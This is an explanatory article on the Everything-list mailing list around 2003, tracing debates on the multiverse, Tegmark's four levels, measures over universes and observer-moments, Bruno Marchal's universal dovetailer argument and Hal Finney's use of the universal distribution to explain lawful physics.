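# The Everything-list in 2003: Bruno Marchal's computationalism and Hal Finney on measure

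## What was the Everything-list, and what was it discussing in 2003?

The Everything-list is a public email list for discussing the idea that all possible universes exist. Wei Dai, a programmer and cryptographer, started it in January 1998, and its members have since argued about what the idea would mean for physics, probability and personal identity.

The list grew out of a thread called "algorithmic complexity of God" on the Extropians list, an older forum for people with high hopes for future technology. Dai had asked there which hypothesis is simpler: that the parameters of our universe are random, or that an intelligent being chose them. He thought one could make the question precise by asking for the shortest computer program that outputs those parameters. Hal Finney (1998), a fellow programmer, wrote in *Re: algorithmic complexity of God* that he found the approach very promising.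 Another member then pointed to a paper by the computer scientist Juergen Schmidhuber. On the afternoon of 15 January, Dai (1998) compared it in the same thread with a paper by the physicist Max Tegmark. He found the ideas similar and complementary, although neither author cited the other. Less than four hours later, he invited the Extropians to join a new list.

In the invitation, Dai (1998), in *ANNOUNCE*, suggested five questions:

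- Which universes belong to the set of all possible ones?
- What probabilities should I give to being in this universe or that one, before and after looking?
- Why do we take both past and future to be non-random, yet think the future the more random of the two?
- Should we expect the universe to have many observers, perhaps infinitely many, before we have observed anything?
- How should we predict the future and "postdict" the past?

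He also offered three papers as a basis for discussion. Schmidhuber's "A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything" describes a single program that runs all computable universes. Tegmark's 1996 paper proposes that every mathematical structure exists physically. Nick Bostrom's "Investigations into the Doomsday Argument" concerns the argument that humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise expect, which relies on treating each person's place in the order of human births as a random draw. Similar reasoning can be applied to one's own place among the universes that Schmidhuber and Tegmark describe.

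Some of the members already knew each other. Dai, Finney and Tim May had all written to the Cypherpunks list, whose members promoted cryptography as a defence of privacy. May, who had a background in physics and had retired from Intel in 1986, appeared on the Everything-list in the summer of 2002. The Extropians list covered some of the same subjects. In November 2002 its members were discussing how far people would accept teleportation and copying. Lee Corbin had drawn up a scale of seven attitudes, from refusing any disassembly of one's atoms to anticipating the experiences of every duplicate. Finney (2002) added an eighth, for people who anticipate the experiences of all conscious beings.

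Issa Rice keeps a public copy of the list's archive. Message 4406 dates from 10 January 2003 and message 5057 from 11 January 2004, so the list carried roughly 650 messages that year. Each page shows the date from the sender's header and a separate "received" stamp, which can fall on different days. The header is more reliable, because the stamps on many 2003 posts are about three hours late, as would happen if Eastern times were labelled "Pacific". Google Groups also holds threads from the list, and members were still linking to an older archive on eScribe in early 2004.

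The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists no threads started by Dai on the Everything-list between August 2002 and January 2004, though he started several elsewhere in 2003. The timeline covers posts that begin a thread and may miss his replies.

### All universes, including the lawless ones

In November 2003, members discussed the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in its own branch. David Barrett-Lennard, who admitted to a weak grasp of quantum theory, asked whether the branches must interact to explain the interference pattern that particles form after passing through two slits. Matt King replied that branches interfere without interacting, just as ripples on a pond pass through one another, and may even cancel out, without exchanging any force. On 10 November, Barrett-Lennard (2003), in *RE: Quantum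 accident survivor*, responded with a rival theory, the transactional interpretation, in which waves also travel backwards in time. He asked why they shouldn't use Occam's razor and drop the many worlds.

Three days later Finney called it "somewhat pointless" to argue about which interpretation describes our universe. Benjamin Udell (2003) quotes his message in a reply, *Re: "spooky action at a distance"*. Finney reasoned that if all universes exist, some obey the many-worlds interpretation, some have a single real branch, and some work by transactions. Where the differences are too subtle to affect anything we observe, he argued, we live in all of them. A future experiment might distinguish between two of these theories, and our consciousness would then divide and continue separately in each kind of universe. He still thought it worth asking whether an interpretation works at all and fits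 the data.

May had approached the matter from philosophy. His long post of 10 January, *Possible Worlds, Logic, and MWI* (May, 2003), traced the history of "possible worlds" from Aristotle and Leibniz to David Lewis, who held that other possible worlds are as real as ours. May argued that a world with our physics but a different history is formally indistinguishable from a quantum branch, so parallel realities are interesting even without quantum mechanics. He acknowledged that the physicist David Deutsch might reply that the two-slit experiment already shows that the other branches exist. May wanted better mathematical tools rather than a theory of his own to promote, chiefly modal logic (the logic of "must" and "may") and topos theory, which describes whole universes of mathematics with their own logics.

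If Finney was right, there is little use in asking which laws are the true ones, and the question becomes how common our sort of universe is among all those that contain people like us. Jesse Mazer (2004) described a problem with this idea in a January 2004 thread titled "Why no white talking rabbits?" If every possible computer program defines a universe, then for any level of complexity, only finitely many programs are simpler and infinitely many are more complex. If all programs count equally, we should expect to find ourselves under enormously complex laws, but we don't.

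The list called a lawless event of this sort a "white rabbit". A theory of all universes seems to make such events common, yet nobody ever sees one. In the same thread, Eric Hawthorne (2004) thought the puzzle milder than it looks, because most chaotic arrangements could never produce an intelligent observer to see them. This explains why nobody observes a universe that is chaotic throughout, but it does much less to explain why nobody sees a universe break its laws after fourteen billion years of order, since observers would have had time to evolve by then.

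### Tegmark's four levels

Members had been discussing Tegmark's 1996 paper for years, as Tegmark (2007) later acknowledged in *A sequel to my 1996 "ultimate ensemble theory" paper*. In 2003 he gave them a more exact vocabulary by sorting theories of parallel universes into four levels. He presented the scheme in a February preprint, *Parallel Universes* (Tegmark, 2003), and for general readers in an article of the same title in the May issue of *Scientific American*.

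Level I is the part of ordinary space so far away that its light hasn't had time to reach us. The laws are the same there, but the starting conditions differ. If space is infinite and matter fills it fairly evenly, every arrangement of matter has to recur somewhere. The magazine version illustrates this with a toy universe that has room for four particles, each present or absent. This allows 2^4 = 16 arrangements, so any collection of more than 16 such universes contains a repeat. For a region the size of our observable universe, the preprint estimates that there are about 10^115 places for a particle, and so 2^(10^115) arrangements, and that the nearest exact duplicate is about 10^(10^115) metres away. Your nearest copy should be much closer, at around 10^(10^29) metres.

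Level II comes from the theory of cosmic inflation, a rapid stretching of space in the early universe. In one popular version, the stretching stops in some regions but always continues in others. Each region where it stops becomes a bubble, a complete Level I multiverse that may have its own physical constants, particles and number of dimensions. Level III consists of the branches of the many-worlds interpretation. Tegmark argued that it adds no new kind of universe, because the histories in other branches also occur far away in space. At Level IV the fundamental laws themselves vary. One universe might have classical physics and no quantum effects, and another might be an empty dodecahedron.

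Finney did much of the explaining on the list. Udell had asked where universes with unusual forms of logic would belong. In *Re: On Tegmark*, posted on 23 April, Finney (2003) placed them at Level IV, since all the Level III branches of our universe share its logic. He also recommended Schmidhuber's picture of a computer running every program as another way to view Level IV, and said that the two agree if every mathematical structure corresponds to a program and every program to a structure. That condition is doubtful, because mathematics contains structures that no program can compute.

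In October Stathis Papaioannou asked whether the multiverse holds perfect duplicates or only very close ones. Citing a paper by the physicists Garriga and Vilenkin, Finney (2003) replied in *Re: a possible paradox* that the duplicates at Levels I and II are exact, because quantum theory allows only a finite amount of information in a finite region. He also reported their result about a civilisation facing the death of its universe and hoping to create a new one and send messages into it. Only finitely many regions could receive the messages, while infinitely many others would receive nothing or would receive fakes that arose by chance. Finney concluded that such messages could not count as a meaningful form of survival.

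### Why a multiverse needs a measure

Finney's conclusion rests on comparing a finite number with an infinite one, which is easy. Comparing two infinite collections is harder, and Tegmark used the whole numbers to show why. In the usual order, half of them are even. If we sort the same numbers digit by digit, as a word processor would, the list begins 1, 10, 100, 1,000, and the even share approaches 100 per cent. Universes that have no connection with one another have no natural order, so a theory has to add a measure, a weighting that sets how much each universe, history or observer counts when we calculate probabilities.

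A theory of many universes needs a measure to make predictions that can be tested. Tegmark explained that when cosmologists reject a model of curved space with 99.9 per cent confidence, they mean that fewer than one region in a thousand would look like ours if the model were true. In April 2003 Finney (2003), in *Martin Rees on the multiverse*, reported a similar test from Rees, the British astronomer. Galaxies can form only if the cosmological constant, which governs the expansion of space, is below a certain threshold. If the constant varies across a multiverse, we should find it somewhat below that threshold, and a far smaller value would count against the theory. Tegmark rated the problem of choosing a measure as mild at Level I, severe at Level II and "horrendous" at Level IV.

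Federico Marulli brought a version of the problem to the list that October. He pointed out that in an infinite Level I multiverse, anything physically possible happens infinitely often. There are therefore infinitely many regions where a gas released into a container never spreads out, and physicists there, using our methods, will arrive at different laws. He asked why we should trust ours. King (2003), in *Re: a possible paradox*, accepted that such "magical" regions exist but gave a reason to think we are not in one. Scientists first worked out the gas laws from large quantities of gas and later found that these laws agree with the behaviour of single particles. In nearly all magical regions the two would disagree, and King thought the exceptions, where both scales are skewed in a matching way, were rare enough to ignore.

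Calling the magical regions "rare" presupposes a measure, because there are infinitely many of them and infinitely many ordinary ones. At Level I, physics provides that measure, since the same random process set the starting conditions everywhere, so the answer is a good one there. Nothing comparable is available for the set of all programs, where Mazer's white rabbits arise.

### Observer-moments and two ways of sampling them

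Members often assigned the measure to experiences instead of universes. An observer-moment is one conscious observer's experience at one moment, such as your experience of reading this word. Members disagreed about which of two rules to use for reasoning about observer-moments. Under the absolute self-sampling assumption (ASSA), you reason as if your present observer-moment were drawn at random from all observer-moments, weighted by measure. Under the relative self-sampling assumption (RSSA), you reason as if your next observer-moment were drawn at random from only those that continue your present one.

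If a world has ten observer-moments of equal measure, eight in Alice's life and two in Bob's, someone who follows the ASSA and does not yet know who they are gives an 80% chance to being Alice. The RSSA concerns which moment comes next, so someone in Bob's first moment can be certain that Bob's second will follow, however many moments Alice has.

Both rules descend from Bostrom's self-sampling assumption. In July 2000, Jacques Mallah credited Bostrom with bringing the term to the list and described "two long-opposed camps", calling the ASSA correct and the RSSA idiotic. Russell Standish (2000) quoted Mallah's message in *Re: PhD-thesis on Observational Selection Effects*. The choice between the rules matters for quantum immortality, the claim that a person always experiences survival because some branch contains a surviving continuation. Saibal Mitra also wrote to the list about survival.

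Mazer (2004) wanted to keep both rules. In *Re: Request for a glossary of acronyms*, posted on 1 February 2004, he distinguished an absolute measure, the probability of being a given observer-moment, from a relative measure, the probability of becoming that observer-moment next. His next experience is unlikely to be that of George W. Bush in the White House, because Bush's memories and personality differ too much from his own. It is also unlikely to be a conversation with a white rabbit, even though his memories could carry over intact, because such moments have little absolute measure. An observer-moment in turn gains absolute measure when many observer-moments with high absolute measure lead to it, much as Google ranks a page highly when highly ranked pages link to it.

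He later compared observer-moments to tanks of water that pump into one another. The level in each tank stands for absolute measure, and the flows between tanks stand for relative measure. For the levels to stay constant, each tank must receive as much water as it gives out. In the simplest case, where every observer-moment passes on all its weight, this means m(B) = Σ m(A) × p(A→B), where m is the absolute measure, p(A→B) is the probability of passing from A to B, and the sum runs over every observer-moment A. Mazer hoped that this constraint, together with a theory of consciousness, would determine both measures uniquely. He had no such theory and said he did not know how to quantify similarity.

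George Levy objected that an absolute distribution over observer-moments, like an absolute frame of reference in space, may be an unnecessary assumption. Mazer (2004) replied on 4 February that he did not claim to know the distribution in advance. When the argument recurred, Standish (2005) agreed in *Re: Many Pasts?* that the two measures can coexist, but said that the ASSA and the RSSA are instructions about which measure to sample from, and that nobody can follow both. As he understood the RSSA, only the moment of a person's birth is drawn from the absolute measure.

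Bruno Marchal, a logician in Brussels, had revived the discussion by reposting Mazer's theory on 31 January 2004. He could not see how it saved the ASSA, but he thought it was very close to the kind of theory his own hypothesis allows. A year earlier, May had written that Marchal was ahead of him in logic and often mentioned C. I. Lewis's systems of modal logic. Marchal used modal logic to try to derive physics from his hypothesis, which he called "comp" and which begins with the assumption that a person would survive having their brain replaced by a suitable computer.

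## Does computationalism imply that physics comes from computation?

In October 2003 Stephen Paul King, a member of the list, criticised "proposals such as those of Bruno Marchal". Marchal (2003) replied on 28 October, in *Re: HARDY and Mathematical versus Physical Reality*, that he had not made a proposal but had a proof that if computationalism is true, physics is a branch of number theory. He referred readers to his website and offered to explain any step they found unclear. Marchal (2000) had already posted a full version of the argument, in fifteen steps, to the list on 31 January 2000 as *UDA (Universal Dovetailer Argument)*.

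Computationalism, as Marchal defined it, combines three assumptions:

- At some level of detail, a digital replacement for your brain would leave your experience unchanged. This is the substitution level.
- The Church-Turing thesis is true. It implies that any universal computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory.
- Arithmetical statements such as "317 is prime" are true or false independently of us, and even of whether a physical universe exists. Marchal called this arithmetical realism.

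By "brain" he meant everything that a copy must include for you to survive, which might extend to your surroundings. In *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*, Marchal (2004) allowed that it could be the whole Milky Way. Nobody can know the right level, so a doctor offering the operation can only bet on it. In his memoir, *The Amoeba's Secret*, Marchal (2023) explained that he was only working out the consequences of the hypothesis, not defending it. Readers who reject the conclusion should reject an assumption or find an error in the argument.

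### The universal dovetailer

The argument needs a program that runs every possible program, which Marchal called the universal dovetailer. Running them one after another won't work, because some never stop, and the first of those would block all the rest.

We also can't filter out in advance the programs that never stop. Suppose a computer could list all the programs that give an answer for every whole number: P1, P2, P3 and so on. We could then write a program that takes a number n, runs Pn on it and adds 1. This program always gives an answer, so it must be on the list, say as Pk. But then Pk(k) = Pk(k) + 1, which is impossible.

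The universal dovetailer therefore gives every program a turn. Starting with k = 1, it repeats three instructions:

1. Start program k.
2. Run each of programs 1 to k for one more step.
3. Add 1 to k.

The programs take turns in the order 1, 1 2, 1 2 3, 1 2 3 4, and so on. Program 1,000 reaches its millionth step in round 1,000,999, after the dovetailer has carried out about 500 billion steps. Marchal had written dovetailing programs, as the computer scientist Jean-Paul Delahaye noted in the French magazine Pour la Science (1998), but in practice one has to stop them before they do anything interesting.

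### From an artificial brain to two cities

For convenience, Marchal temporarily assumed that there is a concrete physical universe and that only the brain in your skull matters, described at roughly the level of molecules. Computationalism then implies that you would survive with a digital brain. It also implies that you would survive teleportation, which is the same replacement carried out somewhere else. One machine scans you, destroys your body and sends the description to another machine, which rebuilds you.

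If the description sits in storage for a year before the second machine uses it, an outside observer sees the delay but you don't. In 2004 Marchal used two diaries to define this difference. The traveller's diary, which the machines destroy and rebuild along with the traveller, records the first-person view. The observer's diary records the third-person view.

The next steps also assume that separate computations do not interfere with each other. If a machine sends you from the centre of the galaxy to one edge, a star exploding at the opposite edge does not affect whether you survive, and neither does a machine there that builds another copy of you. So you would survive duplication, and neither copy would feel a split.

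Suppose a machine scans and destroys you in Brussels, and others rebuild you in Washington and Moscow. Where should you expect to find yourself? Marchal (2001) went through the possible answers when writing to Schmidhuber that January. If you predict either city, the copy in the other will know you were wrong. You can't predict both, because neither copy will feel that it is in two places. If you predict neither, you are predicting your death, which contradicts computationalism. An observer can predict the entire process, but you can't predict your own next experience. Marchal called this first-person indeterminacy.

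He then varied the experiment. If the Moscow machine waits a year, neither copy can feel the delay, so whatever odds you gave before should stay the same. In 2004 he added a case in which the machine leaves the original alive in Brussels and sends a copy to Amsterdam. He treated this as a duplication with no delay in Brussels, so if the earlier odds were even, these are too. He admitted that this is counterintuitive, since the machine seems only to have taken a very detailed picture of you. Finally, a computer could simulate Washington or Moscow in enough detail to fool you for a while. The odds therefore do not depend on when or where a copy wakes, or on whether its surroundings are real.

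### Physics as an average over computations

Marchal next supposed that the physical universe lasts forever and contains a computer running the universal dovetailer. You are about to drop a pen, and your brain is in state S. The dovetailer reaches S infinitely often, in many different programs that continue in different ways. By the previous steps, you might find yourself in any of these continuations, so you have to take all of them into account to predict what the pen will do.

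At this point Marchal could drop his assumption about the brain in your skull. Even if your survival depends on the quantum state of the entire universe, the dovetailer will generate that state, provided a computer can simulate it. The laws of physics must then be the regularities that hold across your continuations when they are weighted correctly. If those regularities differ from the physics we observe, computationalism is false.

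This is a striking conclusion to draw from a few thought experiments about teleportation, and it depends on there being a right weighting.

### Does copying produce a probability?

The fact that neither "Washington" nor "Moscow" is a safe prediction does not show that each has a probability of 1/2. For that, Marchal in his 2004 paper appeals to symmetry, since exchanging the cities makes no difference to the traveller, and then to betting and to frequencies. If a machine duplicates you ten times in a row, it produces 1,024 diaries, and 672 of them record between four and six arrivals in Washington. Most of the copies would find that even odds roughly matched their results. But "most" here gives every diary equal weight, which is the assumption in question. Marchal allowed that some weaker measure of credibility might have to replace probability.

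Delahaye posed a harder version of the problem, in which a machine intercepts the traveller's description and builds a new copy every hour forever. The traveller can't have the same probability of becoming each copy, because the probabilities would add up to either zero or infinity instead of one. Favouring earlier copies, with 1/2 for the first, 1/4 for the second and so on, would fix the total, but Marchal had argued that delays must not matter. Delahaye concluded that the traveller faces real uncertainty but that no probability applies. The universal dovetailer raises the same problem, because it produces each of your states infinitely often.

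Marchal himself found another difficulty. Suppose that after destroying your body in Brussels, the machine starts ten simulations, one of Washington and nine of Moscow. The nine are identical, so the copies of you in them have the same experience. If you count copies, the probability of finding yourself in Moscow is 9/10. But perhaps the nine identical experiences should count as one, which would give Moscow and Washington a probability of 1/2 each.

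Treating identical copies as one fits the rest of the argument, which ignores delays and locations because the traveller can't detect them. But it wrongly implies that you should expect to see white noise, like the static on an untuned television, whatever you do. Suppose your brain has n inputs, each on or off. The dovetailer runs your brain with every pattern of input, so there are 2^n possible next steps, or more than a million for twenty inputs. If each counts once, all are equally likely, and almost all the patterns are meaningless. Counting every copy separately doesn't help, because the dovetailer makes infinitely many copies for every pattern.

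Since we don't see static, Marchal concluded that either computationalism is false or we must not weight states in this way. He proposed weighting the whole computational histories that pass through your present state. This avoids Delahaye's problem, because endless histories are too numerous to list one by one, and probability can spread evenly over a collection of that size. With endless coin tosses, for example, each particular sequence has probability zero, but the sequences that begin with heads have a combined probability of 1/2.

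Schmidhuber called Marchal's claim that the dovetailer generates uncountably many things "nonsense", because its outputs are countable. Marchal replied that he meant only that it produces longer and longer beginnings of every infinite sequence, first 0 and 1, then 00, 01, 10 and 11, and so on. You can't feel how long the dovetailer takes to reach your state, so your uncertainty covers its whole endless run. Schmidhuber was right about the outputs at any finite time, but Marchal's argument concerns the infinite histories that those outputs approach.

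Histories alone do not remove the static, however. Almost every infinite sequence of fair coin tosses is patternless, so Marchal still needed a reason to give orderly histories more weight. He also had to decide when two histories are the same. If you forget what distinguished them, they seem to merge from your point of view, and the trouble with identical copies returns. He thought that weighting programs by their length, as Schmidhuber did, would settle the matter directly only if your generalised brain were the entire universe. In 2001 he said he was "a billion miles" from isolating the right measure, if one exists.

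### What a machine can prove about itself

Marchal decided that he would not find the measure by intuition, so he turned to the logic of provability. He replaced the traveller with an ideal machine that proves theorems of arithmetic and never proves anything false. He then studied what the machine can prove about itself, which he called "interviewing" the machine.

The results come from Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which Marchal's 2004 paper introduces with a puzzle by the logician Raymond Smullyan. On a certain island, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. An islander tells you, "You will never believe that I am a knight." If you came to believe that the islander is a knight, the statement would be false, so the islander would be a knave and your belief would be wrong. So if you believe only true things, you will never believe that the islander is a knight. The statement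 is therefore true and the islander is a knight, but you can't believe this without making yourself wrong. Similarly, for every machine of Marchal's kind, there are true arithmetical statements that it can't prove.

Marchal then looked for a formal way to express certainty about a physical event. Let Bp mean that the machine proves p, so that p holds in every consistent continuation of what it has proved so far. If there were no consistent continuations, any p would trivially meet this condition, so he added that p must hold in at least one, which makes certainty "Bp and not-B(not-p)". If a machine proves only truths, the added condition is met whenever Bp is true. But Gödel showed that such a machine can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that the added condition is met, and provability and certainty therefore obey different logics.

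Finally, Marchal restricted p to statements that a computation can verify, such as that a given program reaches a given state. In 2000 he reported that this gave "a sort of quantum logic", which he found promising. In quantum logic, unlike in ordinary logic, "A and (B or C)" is not always equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and C)".

The resemblance is interesting, but Delahaye thought it too early to say whether it was more than a coincidence. A similar logic is also very far from an equation of motion or the mass of a particle. In January 2004 Marchal described his logic as weaker than the usual quantum logic. Marchal (2006) told the list that one can follow this work without accepting the argument about copies, which motivates it. An error in the thought experiments would therefore leave the logic intact but weaken the reason to think that it describes physics.

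### Can we do without the physical universe?

So far, the argument has assumed that a computer in a physical universe runs the dovetailer. In the last step of the 2000 version, Marchal removed both the computer and the universe. If arithmetical realism is true, it is a fact that a given program reaches a given state at a given step, whether or not anybody runs it. If computation alone explains why we see physical laws, a physical universe is redundant and, by Occam's razor, we should drop it.

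A materialist can avoid this conclusion by supposing that the physical universe exists but is too small, or won't last long enough, to run much of the dovetailer. The rival copies of your brain state would then never appear, and ordinary physics would be unaffected. Marchal called this move "ad hoc and disgraceful" in 2004 but conceded that it is logically possible. In October 2003 he had told the list that the proof assumes nothing beyond computationalism and the ability to reason. That can't be right if the last step uses Occam's razor, which gives a reason to prefer one theory to another but doesn't prove it.

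His alternative was the "movie graph" argument, which he first published in French in 1988. The 2000 version mentions it as a substitute for Occam's razor, and this line of argument became the final step of the eight-step version of 2004. Standish (2016) describes the thought experiment in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*. An artificial brain is made of simple elements in a glass plate, which signal to one another with light. A camera films the plate during a conscious experience. Someone then cuts the connections and projects the film onto the plate, so that every element lights up exactly when it did before.

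If experience depends only on physical activity, the experience should continue. But the plate now has no effect, so we can take it away. The light shining through the film has no effect either, so we can switch it off. All that remains is a moving strip of film. Motion is relative, so an observer moving past a stationary strip should also be enough, and the experience would exist only while somebody moved past it. Marchal considered this absurd. He concluded that if computationalism is true, experience belongs to the computation and not to any physical activity.

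One objection is that a film doesn't compute anything, because it shows the same frames regardless of input, whereas a computer would have responded differently to a different input. The philosopher Tim Maudlin addressed this in a 1989 paper that reached Marchal's conclusion independently. He imagined a machine called Klara that carries out a conscious computation, and another called Olympia that only replays Klara's states from a recording. He then attached a spare Klara to each step of the recording, ready to take over if anything differed from it. Nothing ever does, so the spares never move, but with them attached Olympia would respond correctly to any change. If consciousness requires that ability, we could switch it on and off by connecting and disconnecting machinery that does nothing.

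Both arguments rely on the intuition that a mere recording is too simple to be conscious, and a determined materialist could deny this. Standish also discusses several replies:

- The philosopher Colin Klein argued in 2015 that Olympia is a special kind of machine that looks up its answers, so a computationalist needn't expect it to be conscious.
- If the many-worlds interpretation is true, the spare Klaras do go into action in other branches, so they are not idle. Standish accepted this objection but thought that it doesn't save materialism, because a multiverse contains every possible human experience and the earlier steps then apply.
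- The film exists only because a camera recorded the original process, so the experience may still depend on that process. Marchal's answer was that replaying the film does not produce a new experience at the time and place of the replay.

Standish's answer to the many-worlds objection seems incomplete. Quantum mechanics already assigns weights to the branches of a physical multiverse, and Standish would need a further argument to show that weights derived from computation should replace them.

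In January 2004 Eugen Leitl asked the list a question much like the one about the film. If we keep a complete record of a computation, was the first run "magical" and the record "dead meat"? Marchal (2004) replied on the 19th that the computations exist once and for all, like the decimals of pi, and are never run. He linked the whole experience of a pain, including its apparent place and time, to an infinite set of equivalent computational states, whereas people usually link a pain at some place and time to the state of a device there and then. This also answers King's objection of October 2003 that even a relation between numbers must take some time to come about, because for Marchal time exists only from the point of view of someone within a computation.

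He told Leitl that the conclusion was "totally unbelievable", as it should be if it is true. It depends on a strong form of arithmetical realism. We can agree that a statement about a program is true whether or not anybody runs it, and still doubt that its truth is enough to make anyone feel pain. The movie graph argument supports the idea only by eliminating the alternative. Even if that works, one can still reject computationalism, and Delahaye suggested that arithmetical realism might be the assumption to give up.

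### Comparing the result with actual physics

In his October 2003 post Marchal said he was completely open to computationalism being refuted, perhaps with the help of his own argument, but for the time being he thought the facts confirmed it. His example was that computationalism leads to something like many worlds, an idea slowly becoming respectable in physics. This is weak evidence, because other interpretations of quantum mechanics fit the same experiments. He also argued that incompleteness explains why some facts are contingent, so that we have to learn them by observation.

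King returned in January 2004 with an objection from quantum mechanics. The no-cloning theorem forbids making an exact copy of an unknown quantum state, so nobody could duplicate a person whose mind depends on such states. Marchal (2004) answered on the 28th that a copy must be exact only if it is made at the substitution level itself, and can be approximate if the machine works at a finer level. He also thought it plausible that the theorem follows from computationalism, since it is hard to see how anybody could copy matter that emerges from infinitely many computations. His argument of 2000 contains a better answer. The dovetailer doesn't need to copy an unknown state, because it generates every state that a program can reach, and running the same program twice breaks no law of quantum mechanics.

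The gap that Marchal acknowledged to Leitl is more serious. He had not yet shown that the physical world would look stable from within the computations, and he accepted that too little stability would falsify computationalism. A year later, Marchal (2005) wrote that comparisons with actual physics had so far tended to confirm the hypothesis, but a measure that removed the white rabbits would have supported it much more strongly.

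Marchal kept defending the argument for many years. In *Maudlin's Computation and Consciousness*, a list thread on Maudlin's paper, Marchal (2017) said he had found a way to end the argument at the seventh of its eight steps, or else to simplify the eighth. In *My view of Bruno's theory*, Marchal (2020) still described physics as a measure on the computations in arithmetic, and said this view had not yet been refuted. *Law without law*, published in the journal *Quantum* the same year, also starts from the states of observers and tries to recover an external world from them. It uses algorithmic information theory, the study of how short a program can produce a given pattern, and in this respect it is closer to the weighting of programs by length that Finney defended on the list.

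## If every universe exists, why is ours lawful?

In the autumn of 2003 David Barrett-Lennard asked the list why our universe is lawful if every program defines a universe. Finney answered with the universal distribution, which weights the outputs of a universal computer so that short programs count for more than long ones. Barrett-Lennard found the idea interesting and asked for a fuller justification. On 4 November Finney replied that the weighting follows if all strings of program bits are equally probable. He admitted that this assumption is problematic because programs can be infinitely long, but thought it solved the problem "in a very natural way".

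Mazer's puzzle about complex laws, which he posed two months later, also starts from equal weights. But Mazer gave equal weight to each finite program, while Finney gave it to each infinite string of bits. More of those strings begin with a given short program than with a given long one, so short programs get more total weight in Finney's scheme.

### How random bits favour simple laws

Finney set out the derivation in a message that Mazer quoted on 11 January 2004. It starts with a universal computer that reads its program from an endless tape of random bits, each as likely to be 0 as 1. If the computer reads only the first L bits, the rest of the tape makes no difference, so every tape that starts with those L bits produces the same universe. The probability that a random tape starts with them is 2^-L, which is the program's weight.

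One-eighth of all tapes, for example, begin with the program 101. A 100-bit program has 2^30 (about a billion) times the weight of a 130-bit one. If several programs produce the same universe, its weight is the sum of theirs. No tape counts twice, because the computer reads only one program from it, so the weights total at most 1.

This shows that any one simple universe outweighs any one complex universe, but all the complex ones together could still outweigh the simple ones, since there can be far more programs of 130 bits than of 100. Finney had already worried about this in 2002.

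Mazer instead asked why a computer that never halts wouldn't eventually read the whole tape. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) had described machines that read each bit of input only when they need it. Such a machine can stop reading input and still run forever, for example when printing the decimals of the square root of 17. Schmidhuber treated this as the typical case.

Some programs, however, keep requesting bits, and their universes contain new random events for as long as they last. Each complete history of this kind has zero weight, but together they may have a substantial share of the total. Schmidhuber assumed that our universe is not like this. He predicted that apparently random events, such as radioactive decay, follow a hidden pattern that a short program generates.

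### Which computer?

Barrett-Lennard also doubted that every computer would favour simple programs. With one instruction set, random programs might often loop or stop early, which would favour simple behaviour. Another might favour long chains of conditional instructions that no shorter program could reproduce.

Finney replied that any universal computer can imitate any other if it first reads a translator of fixed length. If the translator takes c bits, a program of L bits for one computer becomes a program of L + c bits for the other, so its weight falls by a factor of 2^c. Two universal distributions therefore agree to within a factor that is the same for every universe.

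But nothing limits the size of that factor. Finney made this point himself in *Computability of consciousness* in March 1999, writing that the constant is "of unspecified magnitude", so one can "cook the books" by choosing a peculiar computer. For any universe, however complicated, one can design a computer that produces it whenever the first bit of input is 1, and otherwise ignores that bit and behaves normally. This computer is universal, and it gives the chosen universe at least half of the total weight.

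Ordinary computers can disagree too. The 100-bit program is sure to keep its lead over the 130-bit one only if the translators in the two directions add up to fewer than 30 bits, which would be remarkably short. Finney's reply works when one universe needs billions of bits more than another, but it can't settle close comparisons. Finney accepted this in *Problems with the Universal Distribution* in July 2005. He wrote that if one computer makes a coin more likely to land heads and another makes it more likely to land tails, "they can't both be right". He hoped that one computer would someday turn out to be the obvious standard, but admitted that this was relatively unlikely.

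Dai thought the choice of measure was subjective. In January 2004 Eric Hawthorne asked him why. Dai answered that there are infinitely many universal distributions, one for each universal computer, and no objective way to choose among them. All of them also exclude universes that no computer can generate. Even if Alice and Bob somehow agreed on the correct measure, Bob could say that he cares more about a universe to which it gives little weight. Dai didn't see how Alice could convince Bob that this was irrational.

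On this view the measure can still guide decisions, but it no longer explains why we see order, because caring more about universes with white rabbits wouldn't make anyone more likely to see a white rabbit.

Paddy Leahy, in a message Finney quoted in May 2005, suspected that the procedure was circular: "We can get whatever answer we like by picking the right measure." If our universe were obviously complex, Leahy thought, people would be writing papers arguing for "natural" measures that favour complexity. A point Schmidhuber had made in January 2004 partly answers this. No probability distribution can treat all whole numbers equally, and for the same reason none can keep giving more weight to ever longer programs. Every measure must therefore favour simplicity eventually, but this leaves open how complex a typical universe is.

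Finney answered Schmidhuber with an example. If the number n has probability 1/2^n, the probability of an even number is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ... = 1/3, whereas mathematicians would normally say 1/2. Finney expected that a universal distribution would also give an answer other than 1/2, and asked whether it was the wrong tool for such questions.

### Should we expect small miracles?

Finney ended his November 2003 reply with a link to an older post on why the universal distribution might lead us to expect a "surprisingly unlawful" universe. This description fits *Violations of physical law*, which he sent on 11 June 2002 (Finney 2002).

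He began with the usual answer to the white rabbit problem. The physicist Stephen Wolfram had guessed that our laws would fit into about five lines of Mathematica code. Laws that let rabbits fly, but not other heavy animals without wings, would have to define a rabbit in terms of subatomic particles. That definition could take billions of lines, so such a universe would have almost no weight.

Finney had found a flaw in this answer the previous December. If the simple laws take n bits and defining a rabbit takes R more, the universe with flying rabbits has a weight of 2^-(n+R). But R bits can define 2^R different objects, and for each there is a universe that makes an exception for it. Together these universes have a weight of 2^R × 2^-(n+R) = 2^-n, as much as the universe with no exceptions.

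A message in another thread, *Re: White Rabbits, Measure and Max*, gives a shorter argument for the same result. A bug added to the program for our universe could make it process the irrelevant bits further along the tape. The bug works whatever those bits are, so the faulty universe has the same weight as ours.

The list's reply in December was that most patterns are random arrangements of particles and would never occur. A pattern of 1,000 bits turns up by chance about once in 10^301 trials, so an exception to a law for that pattern has no visible effect.

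In June Finney pointed out that the trigger could be much smaller. A 20-bit pattern turns up about once in a million trials, and a few particles meeting in a certain way might be enough. If such exceptions made energy too easy to obtain, life might never arise, or might have no need for intelligence. But this argument rules out only exceptions that occur often in nature. Finney expected physicists to find "miracles" when they created conditions that are rare in nature, as in particle accelerators. The exceptions would probably be simple, such as a reversed sign somewhere in the laws. He thought we might learn to exploit one or might destroy the planet.

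He guessed that the universes with exceptions are together between 1/10 and 1/2 as probable as the one without. That puts the chance that we live in a universe with exceptions between 1/11 and 1/3, although earlier in the post he had called this "actually likely".

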